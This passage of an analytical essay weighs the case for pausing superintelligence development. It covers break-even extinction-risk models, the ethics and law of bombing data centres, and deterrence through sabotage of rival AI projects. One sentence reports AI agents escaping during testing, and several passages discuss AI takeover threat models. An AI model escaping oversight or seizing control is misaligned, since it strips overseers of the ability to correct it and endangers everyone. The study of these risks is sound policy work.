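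Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument much further. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only people alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which works out to about 1,400 more years on average.

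Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 if it were launched and didn't kill everyone. Launching it now would then raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The break-even probability is about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the break-even probability is 33 per cent.

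Few supporters of a pause want a permanent one. Besides comparing an immediate launch with never launching, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers delays during which safety research makes the AI less dangerous. It concludes that if the research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should launch at once if the risk starts at 5 per cent, wait about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent, and wait more than nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

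The formula behind these results gives a break-even risk of about 19 per cent. Above that level, another year of research adds more to life expectancy than the year's ordinary deaths take away. The break-even risk falls to about 3 per cent if research halves the extinction risk each year, and rises to about 69 per cent if research removes only a hundredth of the extinction risk each year.

However, Bostrom probably overstates the harm of a short delay. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If his formula used that death rate, the 19 per cent would fall to about 6 per cent, and a 20 per cent risk would justify waiting several years rather than eight months. The difference would shrink over a longer delay, because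 the people now alive would grow older.

He would generally have developers build the most capable systems quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment so that researchers could study the actual systems. This makes sense if the danger begins at deployment, but less sense if a system could escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Someone who fears such an escape would want the halt to come before anyone builds the system.

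### What drives each threshold

The table gives the extinction risk above which a halt is better than going ahead. The last row is for a temporary delay, and the others are for giving up the technology permanently.

| Model and case | Halt if the risk is above | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: lives of 1,400 years | 97% | AI nearly ends death from disease and ageing |
| Growiec and Prettner: logarithmic utility | 45% | Growth reaches 30% a year, and extra income keeps much of its value |
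| Jones: nearly logarithmic utility | 35% | Growth reaches 10% a year, and extra income keeps much of its value |
| Bostrom: 20 extra years of life | 33% | Only people now alive count |
| Jones: curvature of 2 or 3, with longer lives | 29% or 26.5% | AI halves the death rate |
| Jones: curvature of 2 or 3, without longer lives | 4.9% or 1.9% | People soon have enough income |
| Growiec and Prettner: curvature of 1.5 | 0.28% | People are already almost as well off as income can make them |
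| Bostrom: a temporary delay | 19%, or about 6% with actual death rates | Safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year |

### Doubtful forecasts

All of these models assume very large benefits if nothing goes wrong. Jones estimates that the number of researchers, human or artificial, would have to grow at least five times as fast as it does now to reach 10 per cent growth. Growiec and Prettner get 30 per cent growth by assuming that the economy would grow about as fast as computing power has, and that shortages of energy or hardware wouldn't hold it back.

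If AI raised growth by less, a much lower extinction risk would justify a halt for someone with logarithmic utility. In Jones's model, the threshold would fall from 35 to about 12 per cent if AI only doubled growth to 4 per cent. In Growiec and Prettner's model, it falls from 45 to 9 per cent when growth is 5 per cent. With a curvature of 2, the same change in growth lowers Jones's threshold by much less in absolute terms, from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent.

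The medical forecasts matter more and are at least as uncertain. Bostrom himself expects that AI systems just short of superintelligence would be slow to reduce deaths, because new treatments need long trials and take time to reach patients. A halt would also forgo only the benefits that existing AI couldn't provide. If companies could find most of the same drugs with today's systems, halting more powerful ones would lead to far fewer deaths than these models imply.

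Jones notes, though, that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten everyone. Someone who expects less growth from AI should therefore usually think it less likely to kill everyone, so the risk may fall along with the break-even probability.

### Future generations

Bostrom leaves future people out of his calculation and says the calculation alone doesn't support any particular policy. He also cites his 2003 paper, which counted everyone who might ever live and showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. If humanity could last a billion years, a ten-year delay uses up only a hundred-millionth of its future. On that view, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a hundred million.

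This is a better argument for a delay than for a permanent halt, because humanity might die out from something else while it waited. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger from advanced AI against those other dangers. It finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

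Jones's results are stranger, because giving more weight to the future can raise his break-even probability. If AI does not lengthen lives, the extra weight pushes the probability towards zero, as one would expect. But if AI halves the death rate and brings unlimited income, it pushes the probability above 90 per cent, even with a curvature of 3. People who live twice as long eventually make the population larger, so the planner risks the existence of future people for a chance of having more of them. Many people who care about future generations would reject that gamble.

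In the models, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Jones acknowledges that many people think the first is worse, and that their view would lower his figures. Discounting raises them. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept the certain extinction of humanity 42 years after an AI takeover in return for 30 per cent growth until then. With the utility curvature of 1.5 that Growiec and Prettner prefer, the planner would require 196 years.

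*On extinction risk over time and AI* objects to accepting any extinction risk for the sake of ordinary benefits. If people accept one such gamble because the benefits are large, they will accept others for the same reason, and eventually one will end in extinction. For example, taking a 5 per cent risk 50 times leaves about an 8 per cent chance of survival. The essay makes exceptions for AI that lowers the total risk of extinction and for cases in which the alternative is worse than extinction.

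A commenter replied that success with AI might end the series of gambles, because a safe and very capable AI could protect people from later dangers. This is a good reply if the AI would be in a position to protect them, but the first company to succeed might not be able to stop a second from trying something riskier.

### Consent

Assuming a single planner simplifies these calculations, but no such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and company executives will decide whether to deploy the most advanced AI. They think these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks and may also feel forced to by competition. These few people could then expose humanity to a risk that most people would refuse.

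Even a fair vote wouldn't produce a threshold that suited everyone. In Jones's model, poor people should accept more risk than rich people because extra income is worth more to them. Bostrom similarly argues that old and sick people, who may not live to benefit from a later launch, should want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people. He thinks the best launch date would usually be earlier if policymakers gave priority to the worst off.

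Opponents of a halt can therefore make their own complaint about consent, since a cancer patient who would have lived if AI had found a cure didn't agree to the delay. But nobody gave the patient her disease, whereas a developer that caused extinction would kill billions of people who might never have wanted its product. Anyone who thinks this difference matters should require a developer to show that the risk is well below the break-even figure.

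### When a halt shifts development elsewhere

The calculations so far assume that a halt stops anyone, anywhere, from building the dangerous AI. A halt by one company might only let a competitor build it first. A pause in one country, such as the one Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed for the United States, might only let a rival country do so. Bostrom warns that development could move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, or go underground.

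If only the leading developer halts, the danger can even increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's AI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and a less careful rival's would have a 15 per cent chance. If the leader stops for good and there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival goes on to build its AI, the total risk rises from 10 to 12 per cent. With these numbers, the leader's halt reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of building its AI is below two in three.

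This example assumes that the leader's AI would prevent the rival from launching its own. If both would launch, the leader's halt removes one source of danger. The halt might also slow the rival, if the rival depends on copying the leader, and safety researchers could use the extra time. So the argument is strong when a careful leader is only just ahead of a reckless rival, and much weaker when the leader is no more careful than anyone else.

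If one country halts AI development and another continues, the first can still buy many of the medicines that the other's AI discovers. A partial halt may therefore reduce the risk less than a worldwide one but also sacrifice fewer benefits, so the break-even probability is not necessarily higher. However, the country that halted would still lose its lead, and with it some of its influence over how safely others built the technology.

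Every developer can justify continuing by arguing that stopping alone would achieve little. Two companies may both be right about this, even though everyone would be much safer if both stopped. The argument is therefore a better reason to seek an agreement than to give up on a halt, provided that an agreement is possible.

Of the three ways of pausing he compares, Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a company that is clearly ahead to use up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current leaders are only a few months ahead, and it isn't clear who is in front.

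A government moratorium could last longer. But if it exempted national security, AI development might move into military programmes, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended.

An international ban would address the problem of rivals most directly, but only if countries could detect cheating. Bostrom worries that strict enforcement might lead to a global police state or make the ban permanent, while weak enforcement would leave development to states that refused to sign or secretly broke the rules. He suggests that the United States and China could instead suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. A temporary suspension would give up far less than a permanent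 ban, so a much lower risk could justify it. But it would reduce the danger only if researchers used the time well.

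## Moral limits on harming people to avert a catastrophe

Suppose a government is considering bombing a data centre in another country because it believes an AI about to finish training there would escape human control. The numbers here are invented. The attack would kill 200 people who work there and 2,000 others, mostly hospital patients whose doctors rely on its computers. It would also have a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 50 million people, which makes it a drastic measure. The expected death toll is about 1 million. If the attack reduced the risk of the AI killing all 8 billion people alive by a tenth, the expected lives saved would equal the expected deaths if that risk were initially about 0.125 per cent, or one in 800.

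Many people would think it wrong to bomb the building over a risk of one in 700, even though bombing it would mean fewer expected deaths. The patients haven't attacked anyone and never agreed to die for the rest of humanity. As foreigners, they can't vote against the government that would kill them.

### Rights and side effects

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates it with a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. Killing the healthy patient would result in four fewer deaths, but a deontologist thinks the surgeon must not do it.

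An important difference between this case and bombing the data centre is that the surgeon intends to kill the healthy patient as a means of saving the others, while the government doesn't need anybody to die. The attack would work just as well if the building were empty. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, separates harm that people intend from harm that they only foresee. It may permit deaths that are only foreseen if enough good comes of the attack. But if the government also wanted the engineers dead so that they couldn't rebuild the project elsewhere, it would intend their deaths too.

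Some deontologists also allow people to hasten a death that is about to happen anyway. If a falling climber is dragging his rescuer off a cliff, the rescuer may cut the rope. Defenders of the extinction-only rule rely on the same idea when they argue that patients killed in a blackout would soon have died anyway. But the rescuer could hardly justify cutting the rope if the climber had only a 10 per cent chance of falling.

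A government's special duty to its citizens doesn't give it permission to kill foreigners on their behalf. Most people think a parent may save his own child rather than two strangers' children, and a government may similarly send its ambulances to its own citizens first. But the parent may not kill the strangers' children to save his own, and the same limit applies to a government.

### Threshold deontology

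A strict deontologist would say that the government may never intentionally kill innocent people, even to prevent human extinction. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

Threshold deontology is less strict. It holds that rights are binding until the harm to be averted is large enough, and that beyond that point consequences determine what is permissible. With a threshold of 500 lives, for example, an official may not torture an innocent person to save two people but may do so to save a thousand.

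The threshold can be the same for every wrong or rise with the seriousness of the wrong. A rising threshold fits drastic measures better, since blacking out a continent should need a stronger justification than bombing one building. If a government must save a thousand lives for each person it kills, a measure that kills 2,200 people would have to save 2.2 million, and one that kills 8 million would have to save all 8 billion people alive. A steep enough scale therefore leads to the extinction-only rule, but only for the most harmful measures.

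The result also depends on which deaths the government is responsible for. Some deontologists think that people who merely enable somebody else to do harm haven't caused it. In the data centre example, nearly all the expected deaths would come from a war that the other country started in response. If the thousand-to-one weight applies only to the 2,200 people killed in the attack, the break-even probability rises from 0.125 to 0.4 per cent. If it applies to deaths in the war too, the figure is about 125 per cent, so no level of risk could justify the attack. The other country would share the blame for the war, but a government that knowingly provoked it would still bear some responsibility for the deaths.

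The legal philosopher Michael Moore is the best-known defender of threshold deontology. He denies that someone should allow a nuclear war rather than torture one innocent person. He sets the threshold very high, so in ordinary life his view forbids almost everything that a strict deontologist would forbid.

Larry Alexander, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry with Moore, objects that any threshold is arbitrary, because there is no clear reason to set it at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. He also points out that, strangely, a threshold could be met by putting more people in danger. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves a thousand people, and 999 are in danger. Someone could then push one more person into danger, which would make the killing permissible and save all thousand. A government could do something similar without meaning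 to. If it let its food reserves run down, a disaster would kill more people, which might make a previously impermissible measure permissible.

Moore replies to the charge of arbitrariness by comparing it to the puzzle about how many stones make a heap. Nobody can give an exact number, but heaps exist. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, takes Alexander's worry to be that thresholds don't belong in the theory they are meant to rescue, and answers that this depends on how one understands deontology. Cook, in a thesis at Arizona State University, argues that a theory with thresholds is still deontological because the constraints come first.

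The comparison with heaps is a good answer to the claim that no threshold can exist, but it is less helpful to officials, who need to know roughly where the threshold is. An AI that was certain to kill everyone would pass any plausible threshold. The hard cases are survivable catastrophes and small chances of extinction. Moore's reply also doesn't address the person pushed into danger, although a threshold deontologist could refuse to count any danger the decision-maker created on purpose.

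Alexander's other main objection is that the theory may amount to the kind of reasoning it was meant to restrict. A threshold that rises in proportion to the wrong gives the same answers as an expected-value calculation that puts extra weight on the harm officials cause. But the two approaches may differ on what officials owe afterwards. If the patients had rights that the attack overrode, the government might owe their families an apology and compensation even if it was right to attack.

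In the standard examples, the bomb is really there and torture will reveal where it is, so they offer little guidance about probability. A 1 per cent chance of extinction and the certain death of 80 million people have the same expected death toll, but a deontologist need not treat them alike. Someone who has a right not to be killed may reasonably object more strongly to being killed to avert a possible catastrophe than to avert a certain one. If so, officials need a minimum probability as well as a minimum number of lives, and threshold deontologists haven't agreed on either.

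### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, proposed the best-known threshold in the ethics of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he discusses Britain's decision to bomb German cities when it was fighting the Nazis almost alone. British bombers could seldom hit anything smaller than a city, so the policy meant deliberately killing civilians, which the rules of war forbid. Walzer argued, with some hesitation, that Britain could break this rule because it faced a "supreme emergency".

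The danger in an emergency of this kind must be both imminent and grave, and by grave Walzer means "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Both conditions are needed because every army about to lose a battle faces an imminent danger, while a grave danger that isn't imminent may leave time to find another way out.

Walzer sets his threshold for gravity well short of human extinction, at the destruction of a political community, such as a nation whose people face massacre or enslavement. Humanity could have survived a Nazi victory, so his argument is evidence against the extinction-only rule, at least for anyone who agrees with him about Britain. Vermeer is similarly willing to consider nuclear electromagnetic pulses against an AI that threatened the US government, although a government can fall without its political community being destroyed.

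The imminence test is much harder for AI proposals to pass. A rogue AI that was already attacking power stations might pass it, but a foreign laboratory that might build a dangerous system in three years would not. Supporters of an early strike can reply that by the time an AI is visibly dangerous, it may be too late to stop it. That is a reason to drop the test, but it doesn't show that an early strike passes it.

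Walzer's own example shows that an exception can outlast the emergency. He thought the emergency was over by 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, but most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that.

Alex Bellamy argues in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that Walzer contradicts his own account of civilians' rights by allowing the exception, and gives in to the utilitarian reasoning he rejects elsewhere. According to Dissent, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady thinks that states have no special right to break the rules merely because they protect a community. He also finds the idea "too elastic" because it lets people rely on subjective views of what counts as an emergency.

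Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether a country's enemies could use the exception too. The question is awkward for AI because if fear of subjection justified the United States in bombing a Chinese data centre, it would also justify China in bombing an American one. Each government might sincerely believe it was the one in danger.

*Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer, arguing that the exception is tightly limited and fits his belief that political communities have great value. Walzer does seem to apply it narrowly, since he rejected most of the bombing that Britain carried out. But Coady's worry is stronger for AI than for the Second World War. In 1940, anyone could see that Germany had conquered France, whereas officials who feared an AI might have only a forecast and some secret intelligence.

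### Four conditions for bombing a data centre

Officials would need a supreme emergency to justify an attack only if it killed civilians deliberately. Just-war theory, which tries to limit war without forbidding it, also sets conditions for attacks that kill civilians as a side effect. Four of these conditions matter most for the data centre.

Necessity requires that no less harmful action would achieve the same result. The government in the example could try a cyberattack that corrupts the training run, or cut off the supply of chips. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years, and that most laboratories have remarkably lax security. If they are right, bombing would seldom be necessary, because the weaknesses that make AI projects easy to bomb also make them easy to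 disrupt in other ways.

An attack is a last resort only if the government has tried peaceful methods or has good reason to think they would fail. It might start by offering to inspect the site, then threaten sanctions and appeal to the UN Security Council. Officials don't have to try every possible method, and they could skip sanctions that would take years to work if the training would finish in a week. But if they had known about the project for a year and done nothing, they would have created much of the urgency.

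Proportionality compares the harm with the good the attack is expected to do. In the example, more than 99 per cent of the expected deaths come from the small chance of war. Evacuating the building, or persuading countries to build data centres far from cities, would save many of the 2,200 people but would hardly change the total expected deaths unless it also made retaliation less likely. Judging whether the attack is proportionate therefore depends mainly on a guess about how another government would react.

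A reasonable chance of success is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. The bombs might destroy the chips but miss copies of the software, and the other country might rebuild underground. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 27,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in three years, which would be much easier to hide. The attack might still be worthwhile if it gave governments time to reach an agreement, but a government that planned to bomb one site and had no plan for what came next would not meet this condition.

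Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, is a useful comparison. The attack destroyed the reactor, and defenders of the attack think Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But some historians think it led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons programme. So even when a strike destroys its target, people may disagree for decades about whether it reduced the danger.

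### The plea of necessity in international law

A country can sometimes excuse breaking an international obligation by pleading necessity. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the countries owed the obligation or of the international community as a whole. A country can't use the plea if it contributed to the emergency.

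The essential interest can be something less than national survival. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil before it reached the coast. The Commission treated this as an example of necessity. The law therefore requires a much less severe danger than Walzer does, but it is much stricter about the harm the remedy may do to others. Bombing an abandoned ship harmed nobody's essential interests, whereas a drastic measure against AI almost certainly would.

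A case about dams on the Danube shows when a danger counts as imminent. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint project with Czechoslovakia because it feared environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected its plea, partly because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. But the court accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Someone who is sure that advanced AI would kill everyone could use that argument, but not someone who thinks the chance is 10 per cent.

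The plea would probably fail for the data centre in any case, because it can't excuse breaches of the most fundamental rules of international law, which most lawyers think include the ban on aggression. A government whose own companies were racing to build similar systems would also have trouble showing that it hadn't contributed to the danger. The plea might be more useful for milder measures, such as breaking a trade agreement to stop a shipment of chips, although the country might still owe compensation.

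Governments that wanted to bomb a data centre would therefore be more likely to claim self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this to imminent attacks. Training an AI isn't normally an armed attack, so these governments would have to interpret the rule much more broadly.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on enforcement by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for force in TIME in March 2023. More than a thousand people had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He thought this was too little and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

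He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers would accept some risk of one to stop large training runs.

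Some readers thought he was calling for nuclear attacks. He replied that he meant conventional strikes, even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the threat to be explicit because he thought unclear threats had helped start both world wars. When accused of advocating violence, he answered that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that lawful force, though not always right, differs from unlawful force.

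His moral argument doesn't need a low risk threshold, because he is nearly certain that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Anyone who agreed with him would find it hard to object to the strike on moral grounds alone. Transformer's *Book Review* similarly calls the remedies in his later book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, draconian but completely understandable given what the two believe.

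The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes monitoring anyone who has more than eight of the best AI chips. Reason's critical review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes the book's call for a coalition to destroy rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war, on the grounds that "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons."

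Yudkowsky and Soares think force would rarely be needed. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that leaders who understood the danger would want to join a ban because they would not want to die either. A reckless leader might still gamble if he thought AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A coalition of great powers could deter him by making clear it would treat the project as a threat to its own survival. If deterrence failed, Yudkowsky and Soares think saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even war if the other country escalated.

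The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* includes some of the just-war conditions, though it doesn't require a reasonable chance of success. Article XII requires credible evidence and allows "necessary and proportionate" action as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker has to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat is gone. It can't use the attack to take territory or change a government.

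MIRI's researchers have proposed a similar agreement led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an executive council would check after each attack whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China and act by unanimous consent, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself. This would leave smaller countries with little protection.

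Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, think humanity could probably survive most disasters AI might cause, such as cyberattacks or engineered diseases. They are more worried about AI that permanently takes control and plausibly kills everyone. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, pointing out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against much smaller and less likely disasters.

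The comparison supports spending heavily on safety and stopping dangerous projects at home, but it gives little support to an attack abroad. Nuclear regulators inspect reactors and make their owners build thick walls, but they don't bomb reactors in other countries. A 10 per cent risk might justify a treaty without justifying every way of enforcing it.

The most serious criticism is that enforcement could cause the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* argues that the plan would have a huge chance of starting a global nuclear war, and that China would be unlikely to stand by while the United States attacked North Korea. Yudkowsky would reply that people might survive a nuclear war but not a superhuman AI. RAND's finding that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone gives this some support.

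But the calculation also depends on how much the measure would reduce the risk. Suppose an airstrike on a data centre had a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people. It would cause 200 million expected deaths, so it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 2.5 percentage points to break even. Destroying one of many data centres might not do that, even if advanced AI was very dangerous.

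Critics also object to attacking countries that never signed the treaty. On an online forum, a reader of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* told Yudkowsky that he knew of no treaty allowing force against such a country unless it had attacked first. Yudkowsky had cited Osirak as a precedent, but the reader pointed out that the attack was unlawful. The Security Council had condemned it unanimously. Yudkowsky accepts that his proposal is extraordinary and doesn't expect governments to adopt it. He answers that a ban requiring every country's consent would be impossible. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a country that rejected the treaty should regard an attack as law enforcement rather than war.

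Another reader, commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, saw the proposal as a reason to reject naive utilitarianism, the habit of acting on a calculation however extreme the action. A defender could answer that governments already threaten force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky and Soares can cite the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Those strikes show that governments will use force for this purpose, but the critics dispute, among other things, whether they should.

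### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predict that governments will threaten each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country tried to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly degrading a training run and, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. Every country would expect this and so be deterred from trying.

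The threat is broader than extinction. A rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use the AI to dominate other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues think either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so their threshold for severity is close to Walzer's. They want governments to make the arrangement safer by agreeing on steps of escalation, letting rivals see into data centres, and building those centres far from where people live.

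IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims in the proposal: a prediction that threats of sabotage will stop any country from building superintelligence on its own, and a recommendation that governments try to make this kind of deterrence more stable. The prediction is doubtful, since countries have sometimes let rivals develop dangerous weapons. For example, the United States didn't attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, even though it had the only atomic bombs. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to overtake them.

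Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND criticised the threats as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the country seeking total dominance is the one acting coercively. Their reply works if a country really is seeking dominance, but less well if its project is meant to cure diseases or keep up with a competitor, since rivals could fear dominance whatever the project's purpose.

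Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threats would deter anyone, because a country that stopped its AI project would lose about as much as one whose project was sabotaged. Suppose a government that continues has a 90 per cent chance of losing its project to sabotage and a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. If it stops, it loses the project for certain, so it may as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful without preventing superintelligence. The government would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow the work, and threats against the riskiest methods might persuade it to use safer ones. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time. But to make stopping clearly better than continuing, rivals would have to threaten further damage, such as attacks on the rest of the country's economy. That damage would exceed what was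 necessary to stop the AI, and most of it would fall on people who had nothing to do with the project.

The two sides also disagree about what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. David Abecassis, who also helped draft MIRI's agreement, objects that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections expect the process to take months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier trigger if they could inspect each other's data centres.

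They don't think the trigger has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet tested the limit. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants governments to say in advance exactly what they will attack. Vague threats may make rivals more cautious, but they also make it harder for a government to know what it must stop doing to avoid an attack. Clear threats also give civilians near a data centre a better chance to leave before it is bombed.

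## Precaution when both the AI and the remedy could be catastrophic

Every break-even calculation needs a probability of catastrophe, and officials facing a rogue AI may not have a reliable one. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000, another puts it at one in two, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Averaging the two gives about 25 per cent, but nobody has much reason to believe that figure. Being cautious, as many people think officials in this position should be, could mean shutting down the internet to guard against the AI or leaving it on to avoid the harm a shutdown could cause.

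### Weak and strong precaution

This kind of caution is usually called the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) traces it to German environmental policy in the 1970s, and versions of it now appear in at least 14 international documents. Part of its appeal comes from past mistakes, as when governments were slow to act on asbestos because nobody had yet proved that it caused lung disease.

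The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It says people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong version also isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

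Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a government couldn't reject a pause in AI development merely because nobody had proved that advanced AI was dangerous, but it could still reject one for other reasons, such as the cost. Because the weak version covers only cost-effective measures, it would also be very hard to defend nuclear electromagnetic pulses, which would do enormous damage and might not work.

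Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, a company would have to show that a new model was safe before training it. But shutting down the internet also threatens human health, so officials who proposed it would have to show that the shutdown was safe, and they couldn't.

### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

Some philosophers have tried to turn precaution into an exact rule. The best-known candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To apply it, officials only have to list the possible outcomes and rank them, without estimating probabilities.

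The table applies maximin to an internet shutdown, using invented death tolls of 10 million for the shutdown and 500 million for a dangerous AI that nobody stops.

| Option | False alarm | Real threat, and a shutdown would work | Real threat, and a shutdown would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the internet | 10 million deaths | 10 million | 510 million |
| Leave it on | None | 500 million | 500 million |

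Under maximin, officials should leave the internet on, because its worst outcome is 500 million deaths and the shutdown's is 510 million. This holds even if the shutdown is almost certain to work. If the AI would kill all 8 billion people instead, both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally. Maximin never favours a harmful measure over doing nothing unless officials can rule out failure, which may surprise people who expect a rule about worst cases to favour drastic action.

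An alternative is minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of an outcome is how much worse it is than the best result officials could have had in the same circumstances. In the table, a shutdown can lead to at most 10 million more deaths than leaving the internet on, while leaving it on can lead to 490 million more deaths than a shutdown. Officials following minimax regret would therefore choose the shutdown.

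The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar disagreement about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. Someone following minimax regret would add it. Sven Ove Hansson, the philosopher who devised the example, prefers maximin, because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, which here is a dead lake and poisoned animals.

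Neither rule is much use for an untested measure. Maximin would reject a shutdown with a 99 per cent chance of working, and minimax regret would accept one with a one-in-a-million chance. Even officials who can't give a precise probability usually know enough to tell those two cases apart.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only in unusual circumstances. Gardiner (2004), writing about climate change, drew three conditions for using it from Rawls's work. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options it rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. In a later paper, Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic.

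Gardiner uses buying insurance as an everyday example. A family can't say how likely its house is to burn down, but it would hardly miss the premium and couldn't afford to rebuild. He thinks climate change is similar. Nobody knows the probability of abrupt climate change, and some of the possible outcomes are catastrophic. The estimated cost of stabilising emissions was about 2 per cent of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Gardiner quotes, calculated that if the United States permanently lost 2 per cent of its output, its income per person would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

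Now consider a mild pause. Suppose all the leading developers stop training more capable systems for two years but keep their existing ones running.

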